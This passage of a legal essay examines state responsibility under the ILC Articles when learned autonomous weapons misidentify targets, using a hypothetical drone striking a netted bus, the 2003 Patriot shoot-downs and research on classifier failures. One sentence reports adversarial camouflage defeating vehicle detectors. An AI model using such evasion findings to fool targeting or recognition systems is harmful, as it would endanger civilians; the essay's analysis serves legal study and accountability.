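# State responsibility when autonomous weapons fail in unforeseeable ways

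## What makes a state responsible, and which weapons are in question?

State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. Lawyers developed it with human acts in mind, such as a soldier shooting a prisoner or an official seizing a foreign company's factory. An autonomous weapon can strike a target that no person chose, for a reason that no person expected. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), governments wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The soldier who launched the weapon may not have been careless. That leaves the state, but it is disputed whether international law makes a state responsible for a result that none of its agents intended or foresaw.

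Suppose an army launches a munition whose software learned to recognise armoured vehicles from thousands of images. The software mistakes a civilian bus for an armoured vehicle, and the munition destroys it, killing everyone on board. The engineers had tested the software, the commander had good reason to expect armoured vehicles on that road, and nobody can explain afterwards why the software made this mistake.

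### The ILC Articles

The general rules for such a claim are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, usually called the ILC Articles. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, adopted them in August 2001. As Bodansky and Crook note in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, they completed one of the Commission's longest projects; its first report on the subject dates from 1956.

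Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an action or omission is wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches an international obligation of that state. Attribution means that the law treats the conduct as the state's own. It is necessary because a state can act, or fail to act, only through people. Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of all its organs, whatever their function or rank, and an army is an organ. A state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not conform to what the obligation requires (Article 12). The obligation must bind the state at the time (Article 13), and it is no defence that the state's own law allowed the act (Article 3).

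The Articles list six excuses for a breach, which they call circumstances precluding wrongfulness: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Force majeure seems the most relevant to a malfunction, since it covers a breach that an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control made unavoidable. None of the six can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, one of the small class of rules from which states may never depart. Even when an excuse applies, the state may still have to compensate for material loss.

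A state with no excuse must stop the wrongful act if it is still going on, offer assurances against repetition if the circumstances require them, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology. These duties arise from the wrongful act itself, before anyone brings a claim. The later articles set out which states may bring one.

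The UN General Assembly annexed the Articles to a resolution in December 2001, but governments have never turned them into a treaty. They therefore bind states only so far as they match customary international law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, they are widely thought to match it. The support is stronger for some articles than for others. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has expressly called the rule on state organs customary, while some governments point out that courts have rarely or never cited certain other provisions.

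The Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, regularly considers whether to turn the Articles into a treaty. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the committee's debate in October and November 2025, shows that delegations remain as divided as before. Several wanted a convention for legal certainty and, in some cases, to add procedures for settling disputes. Others feared that negotiations would undo a text that courts already use. A third group raised the possibility of a General Assembly declaration, which could reaffirm the Articles without reopening them. The committee postponed the decision. Its draft resolution commends the Articles to governments and brings the question of a convention back in 2028. The Assembly adopted the draft on 15 December 2025 as resolution 80/159, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions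 and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. The delay probably matters little for a claim over the bus, because the opponents of a treaty themselves argued that the Articles largely reflect customary law and work well as they stand.

### Fault depends on the rule that was broken

The drafters deliberately left intention, negligence and blame out of Article 2. They separated primary rules from secondary rules, a distinction insisted on by Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the project its structure. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do. For example, states must not attack civilians or torture people, and they must warn ships of mines. The Articles contain only secondary rules, which apply to every primary rule and govern what follows when a state breaks one.

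In its official commentary on Article 2, the International Law Commission (2007) says that an intention to harm is not a general condition of state responsibility. Unless the primary rule requires a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters".

Primary rules differ on this point, as the commentary's examples show. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, so a state's breach depends on what its organs or agents meant to do. But a state that has agreed by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches that obligation by not enacting it, regardless of intent or of damage to another state. Many obligations fall between these two. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ found it sufficient for Albania's responsibility that the state knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. In the 1980 case over the American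 diplomatic staff held in Tehran, the Court relied on the Iranian authorities' failure to take steps that the situation plainly called for.

The commentary does not make states strictly liable for whatever their weapons do. It says that intention is unnecessary unless the primary rule requires it, but it sets no similar default for carelessness. The International Law Commission declined to presume any particular standard, including negligence or want of due diligence, and left the choice to the interpretation of each primary rule. Whether the state must answer for the bus even though everybody took proper care therefore depends on how the rules on targeting are interpreted, with no presumption either way.

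Responsibility under the Articles arises only from a wrongful act, so harm alone is also not enough. States sometimes owe compensation for lawful conduct, as when a government takes property for a public purpose, but that duty must come from a separate primary rule, and the Articles do not create one.

### The targeting rules

In the bus example, the most important primary rules come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty.

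- Distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers any attack that its authors do not aim at a specific military objective, and any attack with a weapon that they cannot aim in that way or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
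- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions are the steps that attackers must take beforehand: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it to a minimum.

Several states are not party to the Protocol. At the Geneva session of 4 September 2026, Turkey said it was one of them, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The core of these rules still binds these states because, as Bo and colleagues explain, key rules of IHL are also customary law.

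The attacker's state of mind matters differently under the four rules. "Expected" and "feasible" refer to what people could know and do before the attack, so a strike that went wrong in a way nobody could anticipate may satisfy both proportionality and precautions. The wording of the distinction rule is less clear. If an army aims at what it takes to be an armoured vehicle and hits a bus, it has directed its attack at a bus in one sense but not in another. Much of the argument about unforeseeable failures is about which sense applies in law.

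Bo and colleagues distinguish the fundamental prohibitions from duties to secure respect for them. These duties bind states in peacetime as well as in war, so a state might also commit a breach while developing or buying a weapon, years before anyone launches it.

### States and individuals

A state's responsibility is separate from the guilt of any person who acted for it, and Article 58 leaves questions of individual responsibility untouched. After a single strike, a criminal court may try and imprison a person, and the state also owes reparation if it committed a wrong.

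State responsibility also covers a wider range of conduct than criminal law. Criminal law covers only serious violations of IHL that amount to war crimes, and a prosecutor has to prove what the accused intended or knew. A state is responsible for breaching any IHL rule that binds it. For example, Bo and colleagues note that no war crime corresponds to the duty to take precautions in attack, which clearly bears on the bus case. A commander who skipped a feasible check might therefore commit no crime by that omission, even though it puts the state in breach. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime.

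State responsibility also suits work done by many people. International law treats the state as a single legal person, however its own law divides it into ministries and agencies, so a claimant does not have to find one official who was to blame for everything. The claimant must still identify an act or omission that broke a rule, which can be difficult when many teams designed, tested, configured and deployed the weapon.

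The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from the debate about individuals. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used it in the title of a 2004 article on learning machines. He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do, but that the makers and operators of a machine that learns may be able to do neither. International lawyers later raised the same problem about autonomous weapons, and Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, describes their debate as one about a gap "at the individual level". The debate understandably began with individuals, because a war crime requires a guilty mind, and in the case of the bus nobody may have had one.

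The argument does not automatically apply to states. If breach of a primary rule depends only on what the state did, the innocence of its agents does not matter. The gap can reopen if breach depends on what those agents knew or should have known. Among the writers Boutin cites, some find state responsibility an unsatisfactory answer to the problem of autonomous weapons, while another thinks it preferable to individual liability. Boutin thinks state responsibility and individual liability operate side by side, a view that fits the Articles better.

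### Autonomous weapons and learned targeting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Bo and colleagues used nearly this definition in 2022, when governments had not agreed on one. They left out the word "lethal", which is in the official name of the Geneva talks, because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it and what it hits. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that in September 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the talks take place, agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons. The chair explained that the agreed wording is based on what a system can do.

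People still decide what kinds of object such a weapon may attack, and when and where to activate it. An operator may also watch it and keep the power to call it off. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, a weapon still fits the description if a human sets the parameters of its targets. The weapon carries a target profile, a set of features that its sensors and software can detect, and it applies force when something in its surroundings matches. Whoever launches it may therefore not know which object it will strike, or exactly where and when.

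The match can be produced in two ways. In older software, programmers write the rules themselves. Boutin gives the example of a program for recognising apples, in which someone has to code the shape, the colour and every other feature that separates an apple from a pear. Such a program is predictable, and anyone who can read the code can explain its results, but nobody can write a rule for every possibility. With machine learning, engineers instead supply a large collection of images, and a training process finds statistical patterns that distinguish apples from other fruit. This works far better on messy real scenes, but developers and users usually cannot explain a given result, and the patterns may not be ones that a person would have thought relevant.

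Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A ship's gun that fires at any object approaching above a set speed is autonomous, though people may have written all its rules by hand. A learned classifier that only marks possible targets on an analyst's screen is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to attack. A learned system also doesn't have to keep learning in the field. Its makers can freeze the software before they deliver it, and it can still respond unexpectedly to a scene that was missing from its training data. The munition that hit the bus is both autonomous and learned. Its programmers never wrote down what an armoured vehicle is, and an investigator who examines the code will find no faulty line that explains the strike.

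## When is a weapon's failure unforeseeable?

No line of code explains the strike on the bus, but whether anyone could have foreseen it depends on how much of it they would have had to foresee. Engineers expect a learned classifier to mistake some civilian vehicles for military ones, but they can seldom predict which vehicle, where, or what will trigger the mistake. A failure is foreseeable in kind if people could expect its general type, and foreseeable in the particular if they could also have expected its specific trigger before they used the weapon.

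### How learned recognition goes wrong

Target recognition usually has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, describes them as detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which assigns each one to a category. Software trained on labelled images gives each possible target a score, and the weapon attacks only if the score passes a threshold that people have set. The score depends on what was in the training images, and it is not a reliable probability that the object is a tank.

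Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more targets. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compared seven detectors trained on the same infrared images of drones. The detector that missed the fewest drones still missed 42% of them, and 37% of its detections were false. Another missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false.

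Such figures hold only while conditions in the field resemble the training data. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly named 96.8% of vehicles in new images from those places, but only 22.8% in images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, found a similar fall with infrared images taken from drones. On a standard detection measure from 0 to 100, their vehicle detector scored 63.3 on the kinds of image it had trained on, 50.8 on a new collection with similar viewpoints, and 25.6 on one filmed from much lower. Adding real infrared images from the new collections to the training raised the last two scores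 to 67.5 and 52.3, so a lack of such images had caused much of the loss. Lenhard and colleagues found that false alarms can rise too. On one collection, 3% of detections were false for a detector trained on that collection, and up to 76% for detectors trained on others.

These results do not give the error rate of an actual weapon. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a bus from a tank, and armies may have better data than the public collections. A change of setting also does not always reduce accuracy. Lenhard and colleagues tested detectors on another collection, and two that were trained elsewhere scored somewhat higher, on a lenient measure, than the one trained on that collection's own images. The size of any loss is therefore hard to predict without testing in the new setting, which an army at war may be unable to do.

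One cause of these losses is that a network uses whatever separates the categories in its training images, including accidental features. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every radar image and trained a network on the background alone. It still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In new scenes the background was misleading, and a network given only the vehicle did better (30.8%) than one given the whole image (22.8%). A larger model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more. Shaya recounts that researchers had reported the problem in an older radar collection by 2005. A developer today should therefore know of the general problem.

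Networks also tend to give unfamiliar objects familiar names. In another of Shaya's experiments, the networks trained on images from two angles, but ten of the vehicle types had no images from one of the angles. Where the two angles were furthest apart, the networks labelled 89.5% of the pictures of those ten types as types they had trained on from the missing angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but he counted only the names and did not report the scores behind them.

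Infrared cameras add another difficulty, because how warm a vehicle looks depends on its engine, its materials and the weather it has stood in (Eker and colleagues). Partly covering a vehicle can also make it harder to classify. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on photographs of military vehicles that were digitally covered. With about 80% of each photograph covered, one classifier lost 22 percentage points of accuracy to solid bars but 60 to scattered streaks of simulated rain. Extra training on military images raised another classifier's accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its average accuracy across all amounts of simulated snow works out at about 30% before that training and 32% after. Engineers who tested it only on clear photographs would not have seen that the training barely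 helped in snow.

An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a computed camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale model vehicle defeated three families of detectors in roughly 66% to 73% of attempts. Soldiers who discover that a weapon ignores buses also have a reason to disguise their lorries as buses, which would make the weapon's training images out of date.

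The equipment around the classifier can also cause errors, even when every device is working normally. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, a thermal camera apparently adjusted its contrast automatically, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible in the image. In another, text that the recording equipment overlaid on the image triggered false detections.

### The bus example in full

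The munition in the bus example is a small drone with a thermal camera. It circles over an area until its software finds a match, and then it dives. Its developers trained the classifier on 9,000 thermal images of armoured vehicles and 15,000 of civilian ones. They took most of these images at two army ranges and on nearby roads. About a third of the armoured vehicles were under camouflage netting, but none of the civilian vehicles were, because civilian drivers did not use netting at the time. The developers froze the software before delivery.

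The tests were serious. Engineers ran the classifier on images kept out of its training, and they flew the munition forty times, by day and by night. At the attack threshold of 0.90, the classifier mistook 3 of 1,500 civilian vehicles (0.2%) for armoured ones. The engineers also blanked out the vehicles to see whether the classifier relied on the background, and found that it hardly did. This check could not reveal a reliance on netting, because the netting lay on the vehicles and was blanked out with them. The state's reviewers approved the weapon for roads with little civilian traffic, and the manual listed snow and heavy smoke as conditions to avoid.

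Two years later, a few weeks before the strike, bus drivers near the front began hanging netting on their vehicles to protect them from small drones. One of them drove a rear-engined bus up a long hill at dusk. The hot engine and the row of warm wheels resembled the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, and the netting broke up the line of the windows. Either feature alone would have left the score below the threshold, but together they raised it to 0.94.

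The commander knew nothing about buses under netting. A two-hour-old reconnaissance report had placed four armoured vehicles on the road, and according to another report, the police had closed it to civilians that morning. The commander knew the 0.2% error rate, limited the search to four kilometres of road and thirty minutes, and launched. Jamming then cut the video link, so nobody could watch the attack or call it off. The munition killed all 31 people on the bus. The explosion destroyed its computer, and the investigators never learned what part the netting had played.

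### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Weapons with hand-written rules have failed in comparable ways. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the error partly to the Patriot's classification criteria. These covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them.

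Several other things went wrong at once. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's signal and marked the aircraft as friendly, had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

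In a second incident, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign, so these two made up 18% of the total. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Postol hypothesized that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft could have created a false missile target between them. If so, each radar may have worked properly by itself.

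A malfunction occurs when a part stops doing what its designers built it to do. The Tornado's transponder malfunctioned. According to the British account, the Patriot's software applied its criteria correctly, but people had written criteria that did not suit the threat from Iraq and had sent the battery into action without the links and training it needed. In the bus example, every part of the munition also worked as built, but it is harder to say whether the developers built it badly. Investigators can read hand-written criteria and judge them too broad, but the developers of a learned classifier mostly specify how often it may be wrong, and a single wrong answer can fall within that specification.

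The Patriot failures were not a complete surprise. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises. It also pointed out that 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units made millions of observations of friendly aircraft possible, enough that even a very unlikely error might well happen. Hawley found that earlier tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft. The developers had not fully corrected the problem, and the soldiers who used the system either did not hear of it or did little about it.

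### Four meanings of "unforeseeable"

People may call a failure unforeseeable simply because nobody looked for it. Suppose drivers in the region had used netting for years, but the developers never thought to test a civilian vehicle with netting on it. They did not foresee the failure, but an ordinary test would have revealed it. A lawyer would ask whether somebody should have run that test, and the answer would depend partly on how much work it required. Shaya's checks on what a network relies on, for instance, need only two extra training runs.

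In this example, the developers knew that a classifier may rely on accidental features, and they checked for the best-known one, but they had no reason to think of buses under netting. Everybody involved could foresee that the weapon might take a civilian vehicle for a military one, but nobody could foresee that it would take a bus for an armoured vehicle because of a hot rear engine under netting. Whether the law should call the failure unforeseeable therefore depends on how a lawyer describes it. Almost any failure of a learned classifier is foreseeable if described broadly and unforeseeable if described narrowly. International law does not seem to have a general rule for choosing between the two descriptions, so the choice has to come from the particular obligation or excuse in question.

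Engineers may also know the rate of a failure without being able to predict any instance of it. If the classifier wrongly matches 0.2% of civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one wrong match among *n* vehicles is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 0.2% for one vehicle and about 63% for 500. A state that sends many such munitions over busy roads can expect to hit civilians, and it cannot plausibly call their deaths unforeseeable just because it could not predict which civilians would die. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that conditions match those of the tests. The engineers measured the 0.2% on civilian vehicles without netting, and the rate for buses with netting could be far higher. The state could foresee some errors from the test result, but not that they would be concentrated on these buses.

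A failure is most likely to be legally unforeseeable when it results from a mechanism that no engineer had yet described. This category shrinks over time, because once researchers publish one instance, later failures of the same kind are foreseeable. The bus falls outside it because accidental features, changeable heat patterns and the effects of scattered covering all appear in published research, even if nobody had considered them together in the case of a bus under netting.

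### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a failure is foreseeable also depends on who is expected to foresee it. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, Scherer (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon that mistakes a house for a sniper's nest, because snipers in an earlier war had used similar houses, and kills ten civilians. A general had sent the weapon to the region, a major had assigned it to a platoon and a lieutenant had given it its orders. All three had used the same model before without trouble. The designers could not know what it had learned since it left them. Scherer doubts that any of the officers had the information the law requires to hold a commander responsible for a violation. To foresee such an error, an officer would need to know both how the model works and what that particular unit had learned in earlier fighting. The second kind of knowledge is unnecessary in the bus example, because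 the software is frozen and every copy contains the same classifier.

Scherer was writing about individuals, but a state has many officials who know different things. In the Patriot case, the testers had evidence that may never have reached the crews. It would be odd if a state could call a failure unforeseeable when its own test reports described it, just because nobody had passed them on.

A further step would be to credit the state with every inference that someone could have drawn from all its files together. Suppose that an intelligence analyst had photographed buses under netting a week before the strike. The analyst knew nothing about the classifier, and the developers, who knew how classifiers fail, did not know about the buses. The reviewers had finished their work two years earlier. The commander knew the road, the traffic reports and the error rate. Only somebody with both the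 analyst's photographs and the developers' expertise could have seen the danger. Whether the law should combine what these people knew seems to depend on whether due diligence required the state to have a procedure for bringing it together. If the developers worked for a private company, the state could also argue that their knowledge was not its own.

### Learned targeting in current wars

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use AI to find or follow targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that Russia uses drones and missiles that can lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with their operators. Ukrainian intelligence reports that some also search for and choose targets themselves. On the Ukrainian side, a speaker quoted in Мартищенко's Radio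 Svoboda report, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, describes software that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when a person may not see it.

The best-documented strike on civilians took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, describes these as the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. The account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. According to *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, the drone chose its target without a human operator, and its developers had trained its computer to recognise gas tanks. If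 so, the drone probably found the kind of object they meant it to find. The deaths would then raise questions about how people built and used the weapon, but would not be an unforeseeable failure.

Reports from other wars mostly concern different technology. Stop Killer Robots' campaign briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites reports that link military AI to serious civilian harm in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. But there it refers to military AI in general, which includes software that suggests targets to people, rather than to autonomous weapons specifically.

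There is no publicly established case of a learned targeting system striking the wrong people because of an unforeseeable failure. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the explosion may destroy the munition's computer, and the army that launched the munition holds the training data and test records. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators in Zaporizhzhia did recover a computer with readable recognition software. Without such a find, an outsider examining a burnt-out bus can hardly tell a classifier's mistake from a careless or deliberate attack.

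## Is a malfunctioning weapon's strike an act of the state?

A claim over the bus fails at the first step if the strike was not an act of the state. A state can act only through people, and nobody in the army chose the bus. The commander wanted to destroy four armoured vehicles, but the software matched the bus instead. One could conclude that the strike was more like a landslide than a shelling, with no conduct for the law to attribute to anyone.

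The official commentary on the ILC Articles lends this worry some support. Under the commentary, there is no act of the state unless one or more people acted or failed to act. Boutin infers that a harmful outcome cannot make a state responsible unless it originates in human conduct. She also argues that this conduct must have caused the breach or helped to cause it. On this reasoning, an operator who sits beside a machine but cannot influence it may have done nothing that the law could attribute to the state.

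### The launch and the attack

The simplest reply is that the launch was the state's conduct, because Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ an act of the state, and the strike was a consequence of the launch. The International Law Commission considered it crucial that an event be "sufficiently connected to conduct" attributable to the state. In the bus example the connection is close, because nobody else redirected the munition between launch and explosion, and the commander had fixed the stretch of road, the time limit and the kind of target. The commander did not pick out the bus, much as a gunner who fires at map coordinates does not pick out the people standing there.

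Besides the commander, Article 4 covers the reviewers who approved the munition, the officers who wrote its manual and the analyst who photographed buses under netting. They all worked for state organs, so whatever they did or failed to do in their jobs was the state's conduct. Whether the law also combines what they knew is a separate question.

Other lawyers see no need to show that the strike was a consequence of the launch. They regard the attack itself as the act and the munition as only the instrument the army used to carry it out. A claimant would then have to show that members of the armed forces carried out an attack, and what they hit would be a further fact about that attack.

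### Gaeta's argument from the act of state

*Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta 2024) gives the fullest defence of this view, starting from criminal law. The official definition of the war crime of attacking civilians lists two separate elements: the accused directed an attack, and the object of the attack was civilians. The first is the act, and the second is a circumstance that makes the act criminal. If the weapon fails and hits civilians, the user has still directed an attack, but the failure is relevant to that circumstance and to what the user knew or intended.

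Gaeta then applies similar reasoning to states, relying mainly on the history of the ILC Articles. Roberto Ago described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causation. He reasoned that a state has no body and so cannot itself pull a trigger. Its acts in law are things people did that a legal rule assigns to it. The Commission accepted this and wrote in its commentary that attribution rests on legal criteria "and not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality".

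On this account, the function a person was performing connects their conduct to the state. A commander who launches a munition in wartime is performing a state function, whatever the munition does next. Causation can still matter at a later stage, as part of proving a breach, because some primary rules require that the state's conduct caused damage. Gaeta adds that a general requirement of causation would force lawyers to recognise an "event contrary to international law" that is not yet anybody's wrongful act, and the Articles contain no such category.

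The wording of the targeting rules also helps her case, because they bind the parties to the conflict directly. The law of the sea, by contrast, obliges states to require the master of a ship to rescue people in distress, so lawyers debate whether the duty applies to a ship with no master on board. Removing the human operator from a weapon does not raise the same doubt, because the ban on attacking civilians was never addressed only to operators.

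Gaeta's last argument is that the opposite view would make it even harder for outsiders to establish violations. Armies already keep most information about their attacks secret, and under that view they could also disown a strike because their software was unpredictable and nobody could explain it. This is a good reason for courts to resist the view, but it does not show what the law is. The drafting history is better evidence of that, and it clearly supports her on the main point. It leaves some questions about causes open, because the Commission still wanted the event to be sufficiently connected to the conduct. Those questions do not affect the bus case, since the strike meets either test.

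### Boutin's account of use and development

Boutin also attributes such strikes to the state, but on the basis of different human conduct. If a soldier uses recognition software merely as an aid to vision, the soldier's own conduct is enough. Some air-defence systems detect and fire at incoming threats by themselves once a crew has switched them to automatic mode. The crew may be able to abort an engagement but has little time and little knowledge of the situation, so Boutin relies on the conduct of the people who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. When software recommends targets faster than an operator can assess them, she relies on the conduct of either the operator or the officials who adopted the system, depending on how much control the operator really had.

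She has doubts about a possible future system that people might regard as an independent and perhaps sentient agent, because its link to any human conduct could be too weak to attribute its acts to the state. She suggests that one could then treat the system itself as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, but she dislikes the implication that machines might have moral agency or legal personality.

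Gaeta objects that this is inconsistent. If the decision to deploy an air-defence system is a sufficient cause of what it later does, the decision to deploy a more independent system should be too. And if causation is that broad, the requirement excludes nothing. The objection is sound, but Gaeta and Boutin disagree about less than it suggests. Gaeta takes Boutin's doubtful category to consist of weapons that no operator can override, which would include the munition in the bus example after jamming had cut its video link. But Boutin describes speculative machines far beyond that. She treats weapons that operate fully autonomously once activated like air-defence systems, and attributes their strikes to the state. Under both accounts, the strike on the bus is therefore an act of the state, and Boutin concludes that the rules of attribution leave no responsibility gap.

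Boutin's approach is more useful for what happened before the launch, since a ministry that develops or buys a weapon is also a state organ. In the bus example, the state's purchase of the munition, the reviewers' approval and the launch are separate acts on different dates. Even if the launch was lawful, a claimant can still argue that one of the earlier acts was not.

Attributing a strike to the state does not show that the state did anything wrong. A lawful attack on a tank is also an act of the state. In 2002, a committee reviewing an arbitral award in the *Vivendi* case, a dispute between investors and Argentina, pointed out that attribution "has nothing to do with the standard of liability or responsibility".

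### The comparison with a disobedient soldier

Lawyers sometimes compare a weapon that goes wrong with a soldier who ignores orders. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) attributes an organ's conduct to the state even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that it was acting in its official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a French citizen, taken him to their barracks and later killed him. Nobody had authorised this, but Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their position and the army's premises.

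The comparison with soldiers supports attributing a malfunctioning weapon's strike to the state. A state cannot disown its soldiers' conduct merely because it did not want them to act as they did. It would be strange if the state were responsible for a soldier who defied an order not to fire on buses, but not for a munition that the same army had built, bought and launched. If anything, attribution should be harder to justify for the soldier, who can decide to disobey.

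But Article 7 does not apply directly to the munition. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (edited by Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), Samuli Haataja examined the question for software that carries out cyber operations by itself. He concluded that the test is whether the official exceeded their authority by using the software, not whether the software did something unexpected. In the bus example, the commander followed the manual and had permission to launch, so nobody exceeded their authority and Article 4 is enough without Article 7.

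Treating the munition as an organ or agent would also conflict with how the Articles use those words. Under Article 4, an organ includes "any person or entity" with that status in the state's own law. According to the commentary reprinted by the United Nations, this phrase covers natural and legal persons, such as an office holder, a department or a commission, and a munition is neither kind of person. Article 7 depends on the distinction between official and private conduct, which makes no sense for a munition because it has no official capacity to step outside.

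Machines are not organs of the state today because of how the law defines organs and persons. A state could try to change this by giving software legal personality. Haataja sees no conceptual obstacle to treating such software as an entity under the Articles, but thinks the state would gain little. If the software remained completely dependent on the state, international law could still treat it as an organ in fact, so the state could not escape responsibility by changing the definition in its domestic law.

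Calling the machine an agent also has a practical drawback. Attribution would then probably rest on Article 8, which covers the conduct of people outside the state's organs if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a study of how legislatures could oversee autonomous cyber weapons, warn that relying on Article 8 makes attribution harder. The state could reply that it had lost control of the weapon, which seems to be what happens in a malfunction. That reply fails under Article 4, because the army is an organ whether or not it controls every movement of its munitions. For very advanced systems, Boutin suggests combining Article 8 with Article 7, but Gaeta points out that Article 7 extends only to conduct attributed under Articles 4 to 6.

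### All acts of the armed forces

Two treaties on the law of war contain a wider rule for soldiers. Article 3 of Hague Convention IV of 1907 and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which is almost identical, make a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and provide for compensation.

Neither article mentions official capacity. Some commentators therefore think the rule covers even what soldiers do as private individuals, which Article 7 leaves out. Gaeta cites the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, who reasoned that soldiers at war are more likely than other officials to be in situations where nobody can tell whether they are acting for the state. The International Law Commission (ILC) cited Article 91 for the narrower point that a state is responsible for acts contrary to orders. If the wider reading is correct, it prevails over Article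 7 in an armed conflict, because the ILC Articles give way to special rules under Article 55.

In the main version of the bus example, the treaties make no difference because the commander acted officially. They could matter if a soldier stole a munition and launched it at a road used by a business rival's buses. The state might argue under Article 7 that this was a private crime, but that argument would fail if "all acts" means what it appears to mean. Even this wider rule concerns acts committed by *persons*, so it makes the state responsible for more of what soldiers do but does not make the munition a member of the armed forces.

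### Contractors who operate or retrain the weapon

Armies often buy services along with weapons. If a company's technician had launched the munition instead of a soldier, Article 4 would not cover the technician's conduct, because the company is not a state organ. A claimant could try two other rules.

Article 5 applies if the state's law empowers the company to exercise "elements of the governmental authority" and the company was acting in that capacity. The usual example is a private firm that runs a prison. A law that authorised a company to defend a stretch of the front with armed drones would very probably qualify, and Article 7 would then also cover the company's acts that exceeded its authority. An ordinary service contract might not confer such a power.

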